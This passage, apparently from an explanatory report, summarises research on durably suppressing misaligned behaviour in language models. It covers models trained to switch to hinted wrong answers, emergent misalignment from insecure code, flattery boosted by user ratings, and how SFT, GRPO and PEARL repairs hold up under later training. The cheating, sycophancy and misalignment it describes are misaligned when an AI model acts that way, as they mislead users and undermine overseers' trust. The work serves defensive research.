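Suppose β is 4, and flattering answers score 0.1 lower than others on accuracy and 0.6 higher on user ratings. With flattery at 20%, each covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 times the difference in score. Accuracy then lowers flattery by 0.4 percentage points and user ratings raise it by 2.4, which together give the rise from 20% to 22%. OpenAI did a rough version of this calculation when it checked whether the Nerdy reward scored answers with goblins higher. But like the tilt formula, the approximation cannot explain why goblins spread to conversations without the Nerdy instructions.

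### Further training when the original cannot be repeated

A developer may have neither the original data nor the computing power to retrain a model. The only way left to change the weights is to train the existing model further against the behavior. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) judge such repairs by how much of the behavior disappears immediately, how well the repair survives later training, and how much general ability the model keeps. They call this approach post-hoc suppression, but it changes the model's weights and does not target any particular internal feature.

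The first test used models trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions. A hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed option E, pointed to a wrong answer, and the models learned to follow it. The cheating rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the hint but changes to the hinted wrong answer when the hint is present. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

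All the repairs used 1,000 other questions with misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on sound reasoning and correct answers. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gave the model 1 point for the correct option and −1 for the planted one. The researchers' own method, PEARL, adds practice in recovering from a bad start. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers in which the misbehaving model follows the hint.
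2. Cut each one off at a random point within its first 256 tokens.
3. Have the model continue from there, as well as from the ordinary prompt.
4. Reward good continuations, and train only on the part the model has just written.

The reasoning is that ordinary reinforcement learning soon makes most of the model's answers good. The model then rarely starts a bad answer, so it never learns to correct one partway through. Later training that makes a bad opening more likely can then bring back the whole behavior.

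The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs. The third column shows cheating after further training on 2,000 examples of the original cheating, and the fourth shows cheating after separate further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

| Repair | Cheating after the repair | After more cheating examples | After unrelated examples | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
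| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% | 57.2% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% | 56.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% | 58.7% |

PEARL did best on every measure, with accuracy at about the original model's 57.5%, but cheating still rose tenfold after 2,000 bad examples. The fourth column may matter more to developers, since companies often keep training a model on harmless data after repairing it. Unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate under all three repairs, though PEARL's rate started much lower.

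The results were less favorable to PEARL on Qwen3-4B. It reduced cheating from 71.9% to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for plain supervised fine-tuning, but after 500 new cheating examples, both repaired models cheated about 7.5% of the time. After 2,000, the model repaired with supervised fine-tuning cheated much less. He et al. suggest that supervised fine-tuning benefits from examples that directly target the hint, but supervised fine-tuning used the same examples on GPT-OSS-20B and held up worse there.

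The Qwen results also show that a repair can nearly eliminate misbehavior and still leave the model unable to do its task. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the bad answers less probable, reduced cheating to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method, but the repaired model answered fewer than 1% of the questions with hints correctly. GRPO with no supervised training beforehand left cheating at 74.8% and halved accuracy on ordinary questions.

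The second test used emergent misalignment from insecure code, which has no single cue for a developer to target. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the code, and 29.5% of its answers to the usual questions became misaligned. They then repaired it with 500 general safety questions and retrained it on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning here:

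| Repair | Misaligned answers after the repair | After 18,000 insecure code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The same 18,000 examples raised misalignment in the original GPT-OSS-20B from 1.5% to 26.5%, so PEARL left the model more resistant than it had been before it was trained to misbehave. The pattern also held on 48 questions not used in training or the main evaluation.

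Some of PEARL's advantage over GRPO comes from extra computation, because it writes up to three times as many answers. In a comparison without the initial supervised training, the researchers gave both methods 24 answers per prompt. After training on the insecure code, 1.5% of the GRPO model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. GRPO with only 8 answers per prompt had reached 3.2%, so the extra answers closed only part of the gap. Even with the extra answers, PEARL needs far less computation than retraining. The main runs took 60 training steps, which on the 8-billion-parameter model in the cost example would use well under a ten-thousandth of the computation of its original training.

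PEARL doesn't require the developer to know what taught the behavior, but the developer must be able to produce and recognize it. In the second test, the same language model judge scored the answers and measured the final results. Three other judges also ranked PEARL best, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to write answers that one judge scored highly. Any judge could miss a subtler fault, though, and the cut-off answers cover only the kinds of failure that one misbehaving model showed. The misalignment tests used ordinary questions, so they could have missed the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after benign fine-tuning.
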